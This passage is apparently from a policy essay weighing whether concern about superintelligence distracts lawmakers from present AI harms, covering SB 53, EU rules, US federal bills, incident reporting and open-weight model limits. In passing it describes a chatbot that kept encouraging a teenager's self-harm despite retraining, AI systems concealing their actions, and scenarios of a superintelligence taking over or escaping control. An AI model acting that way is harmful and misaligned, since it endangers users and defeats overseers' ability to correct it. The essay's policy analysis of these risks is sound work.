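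These examples show that lawmakers kept working on present harms, but not whether they would otherwise have done more. A better test is whether the places that were busiest with future dangers did less about present ones. In 2025 California enacted SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and a law on companion chatbots two weeks apart. The EU banned nudification tools just as its powers over frontier models were coming into force. Congress, which has passed no law on frontier models, has not been unusually productive on discrimination or chatbots either. This pattern makes it unlikely that work on one subject regularly displaces work on the other, though it doesn't prove that the two help each other, because growing interest in all AI issues could also explain it.

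The EU postponed its duties for hiring and credit software, which address present harms, but not those on loss of control. This looks like the best example for critics who say that preparing for superintelligence takes effort away from present harms. But the delay came from late technical standards and company lobbying, which are hard to blame on that preparation. Dropping the rules for general-purpose models would not have finished the standards any sooner.

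The critics have some support from Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally discuss global problems, just as climate summits spend more time on warming than on habitat loss. This is a fair defence of the agenda, but fraud and discriminatory software also cross borders, and ministers rarely spend two days on AI.

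### Whether warnings help companies write the rules

Gebru says that technology leaders market unreliable products as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation so that they can avoid liability under existing laws. This regulatory capture would lead to present harms being neglected because companies would write their own rules, even if legislators had enough time and resources to address both present harms and superintelligence.

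Some events in 2026 fit this. The first national response to the September warnings was the White House Accord, which is voluntary. In June, OpenAI had published a policy blueprint that proposed mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models, but without letting the evaluators approve or block their release. This goes further than self-regulation, but a large company could easily accept it.

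The industry's lobbying fits less well with the idea that companies use warnings of extinction to avoid liability. When NetChoice fought SB 1047, it called the bill's catastrophic harms "entirely theoretical", which it would have had little reason to do if companies gained from legislators believing in them. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. The proposals before Congress in December would also let the government block dangerous models, and one would make developers liable for unintended actions that harm other people. If the warnings were meant to reduce companies' liability, they had begun to have the opposite effect.

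A company that accepts rules on catastrophic risks may use them to argue against rules on discrimination, by saying that it is already regulated. Lawmakers can guard against this by stating in the new statute that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety still apply.

### The opposite complaint

Conversely, some people who worry about extinction think that modest rules on present harms use up the political will needed to address larger dangers. A legislator who has voted to ban nudification apps can tell voters that she has dealt with AI. Weber described a related habit, the single-action bias, in which people take one precaution against a danger and then stop, apparently because the first step relieves their worry.

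A second version of the complaint is political. Arguments about biased or censored chatbots had become partisan in the United States by 2025, and some advocates think this made officials hostile to anything called "safety". An official who connects "AI safety" with political correctness may dismiss warnings about loss of control. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the administration opposed most AI regulation at the time, so it might have been just as unreceptive if nobody had complained about bias.

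The argument also has a technical version, which is that developers can train a model to stop producing a particular kind of bad output without making the model easier to control in general. Regulators who judge progress by the number of visible faults could then believe models are getting safer while they are becoming more dangerous. This seems right as a warning about how to measure safety, but it isn't a reason to leave the faults unfixed.

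Hoes and Gilardi's main result concerns how headlines about extinction affect views of immediate harms, so it doesn't settle the reverse claim, that attention to present harms takes effort away from preparing for superintelligence. The legislative record gives that claim little support. California passed laws on deepfakes in 2024 and still passed SB 53, which covers frontier models, the next year. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025, and Congress had still enacted nothing on frontier models by December 2026. That is consistent with the claim, but Congress hadn't enacted anything on frontier models before the Act either.

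### Whether small harms can add up to an existential one

In a 2023 paper, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher proposed a truce between people who focus on short-term AI risks and those who focus on long-term ones. They accept that people will keep disagreeing about probabilities, but want them to assess each risk separately from arguments about who gains when it gets attention. Otherwise, they warn, governments may manage neither kind of risk. Price cites them in support of a joined-up approach, which he thinks would avoid inefficient specialisation. This is good advice for a research community, but it is less useful to an official who has already heard both assessments and can hire someone to work on only one of the risks.

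The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further and questions the division itself. She distinguishes decisive existential risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative existential risk. On the accumulative account, AI's smaller harms build up and reinforce one another:

1. Manipulation and synthetic media make people less able to agree on facts.
2. Cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption weaken institutions and trust in them.
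3. Weakened institutions are worse at dealing with each new problem, so damage accumulates faster than anyone repairs it.
4. A shock that a healthy society would have survived then causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

If she is right, people who work on disinformation are also working on existential risk, and part of the conflict disappears. But the accumulative account is only at the first degree of demonstration, as is the similar worry about reliance on AI, which Bengio and colleagues call highly speculative. It also doesn't cover every present harm. A sexual deepfake can ruin someone's life without weakening civilisation, and its victim still deserves protection. And the account wouldn't satisfy someone who expects a sudden takeover, because a country with excellent rules on disinformation could still lose control of a superintelligence.

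Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue more modestly that fixing AI's present problems could help prevent extinction. On a stronger version of the argument, existential risk depends on human failings such as carelessness and malice, which we already have good reason to correct, so we hardly need to prepare for superintelligence separately. Swoboda and colleagues reply that having one reason to correct these failings doesn't remove the need for other work, and that we may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Their reply is convincing, since a safety inspector who wants to prevent carelessness at a nuclear plant still has to know how reactors melt down.

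### One incident report with two uses

An incident-reporting rule can serve both present safety and preparation for superintelligence. Suppose a law requires AI companies to report any case in which a system contributes to a serious injury, or acts outside its instructions in a way that affects somebody else. One company reports that its chatbot kept encouraging a teenager to harm himself after the company had trained it to stop. Child safety officials can then demand a repair. Researchers who study loss of control learn from the same report that training didn't reliably change the model's behaviour, and can ask whether the same method protects against worse behaviour.

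The shared system also saves work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that setting up a reporting office and its database takes 600 staff-days, and that reading 1,000 reports a year takes half a day each. Two separate offices, one for present harms and one for frontier risks, would together need 1,700 staff-days in the first year, while a joint office would need 1,100. The saving comes from setting up one office instead of two, so it is largest at the start, when a new regulator is usually short of staff.

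Whether a reporting duty helps with both present harms and preparation for superintelligence depends on its wording. A form that covers only injuries would miss the July break-ins, in which nobody was hurt, and one limited to catastrophic risk would miss most fraud and discrimination. To be useful for both purposes, the form should also record which model was involved, which safeguards were active and whether the system concealed what it was doing. SB 53's reporting duty is narrower, because legislators wrote the law to address catastrophic risk.

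### Dividing 100 staff-days

Other tasks can't share staff in this way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agency has 100 staff-days. It could check how ten companion chatbots respond to suicidal users, at ten days each. Checking one of the six most popular chatbots prevents half a death on average, because so many people use it, while checking one of the other four prevents a tenth of a death. The agency could also test a frontier model for signs that it would escape human control, which takes at least 40 days.

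| Days on chatbots | Days on the frontier model | Deaths prevented by the chatbot checks, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 40 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |

Testing the frontier model for 40 days therefore means preventing 0.4 fewer deaths. If the test might avert a disaster that would kill a million people, it is worth doing as long as it reduces the chance of that disaster by more than 1 in 2.5 million. If a useful test took all 100 days, it would have to reduce the chance by more than about 1 in 300,000.

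An official who thinks the test reduces the chance by 1 in 100,000 would count it as preventing ten deaths, and would give it the full 100 days if necessary. A colleague who thinks the reduction is 1 in 100 million would count it as preventing a hundredth of a death, and would spend the time on chatbots instead. In this example, testing the frontier model always takes time away from work on present harms, so all three premises of the distraction claim hold. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the test reduces the chance, which nobody can measure.

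Even with that uncertainty, a small programme on future dangers is much easier to defend than a complete change of priorities, because the first 40 days replace only the agency's least useful checks. The total also need not stay at 100. If concern about superintelligence persuades the legislature to pay for another 40 days, the agency doesn't have to give up any chatbot checks. Critics who worry about distraction could usefully look at whether new frontier duties come with new staff.

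### A bargain over state laws

In June 2026, a month before the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Transformer, which calls it the best and most serious AI safety bill up to that time, the 269-page draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and set transparency rules similar to SB 53's. Frontier developers would also have to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions were adequate, as well as whether they followed their own plans. The draft didn't force companies to obey the auditors, but an aide to Trahan said the final bill would.

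In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model "development" for three years. States could still regulate "deployment", meaning how companies offer models and how people use them. The draft's sponsors said the override targeted only frontier safety. Critics replied that it could also block some state bills on child safety without an adequate federal replacement.

Both readings are plausible because the line between development and deployment is unclear. A state law that requires a chatbot to remind children to take breaks is probably about deployment. A law that requires a company to train the chatbot not to encourage self-harm could count as a rule on development, even though it deals with a present harm. The draft would therefore mostly have replaced state frontier rules with federal ones, though it could also have affected some state laws on present harms.

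Many AI safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, opposed such a deal, although the distraction claim implies that groups worried about catastrophe would accept it. Their motive may not have been to protect children, since the override would also have stopped states from tightening their own frontier rules. The policy analyst Anton Leicht favoured the deal because it would start building a federal regulator at once, whereas waiting for a better bill could waste time the country didn't have.

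House Democrats signalled strong opposition, partly because they didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterms. Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too, and some senior Republicans thought the override too narrow. The revised FRONTIER Act that Trahan supported in December would leave stronger state laws in place.

Of the cases so far, this draft comes closest to a conflict between the two aims, though the conflict had little to do with attention. Supporters of frontier rules needed votes from people who wanted to override state laws, so they could trade away protection against present harms to get them. The same could happen whenever a frontier bill needs support from legislators who want something else in return. Separate votes would prevent the trade but might leave the frontier rules without a majority. A narrower solution would be to list subjects that states may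 still regulate, such as child safety, fraud and discrimination, and to let state rules on those subjects cover both training and use.

### Models that anyone can download

Limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could create a conflict that no wording of the law could remove. People who fear catastrophe have a strong reason to want these limits for the most capable models, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it after discovering that it helps people make weapons.

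The same limits would have mixed effects on present harms. No company monitors the requests of someone who makes sexual deepfakes on a home computer with a downloaded image generator, so limiting such generators could protect people now. But open models let outside researchers look for bias without a company's permission, and let a hospital keep patients' records on its own machines. They also give small firms and poorer countries an alternative to a few American suppliers. Gebru and colleagues listed concentration of power among the harms the pause letter ignored, and a ban on powerful open models would probably increase that concentration.

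A limit on open models that applied only above 10²⁶ training calculations would do almost nothing about deepfakes, because ordinary image generators need far less computing power. Researchers and small firms who wanted the largest open models would still lose access to them. A limit based on what a model can do, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, would affect fewer harmless models, but regulators would need reliable tests to apply it.

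Governments can reduce the loss from restricting model weights, but they can't eliminate it. Gebru and colleagues asked companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and a law could require this without making anyone release the weights. Approved researchers could examine a restricted model under supervision. Neither measure would help a small company that wants to build its own product but would have to rent a model from a larger rival. The small company's owner would pay a definite cost now to reduce a danger that may not exist, and might reasonably ask the government for compensation.
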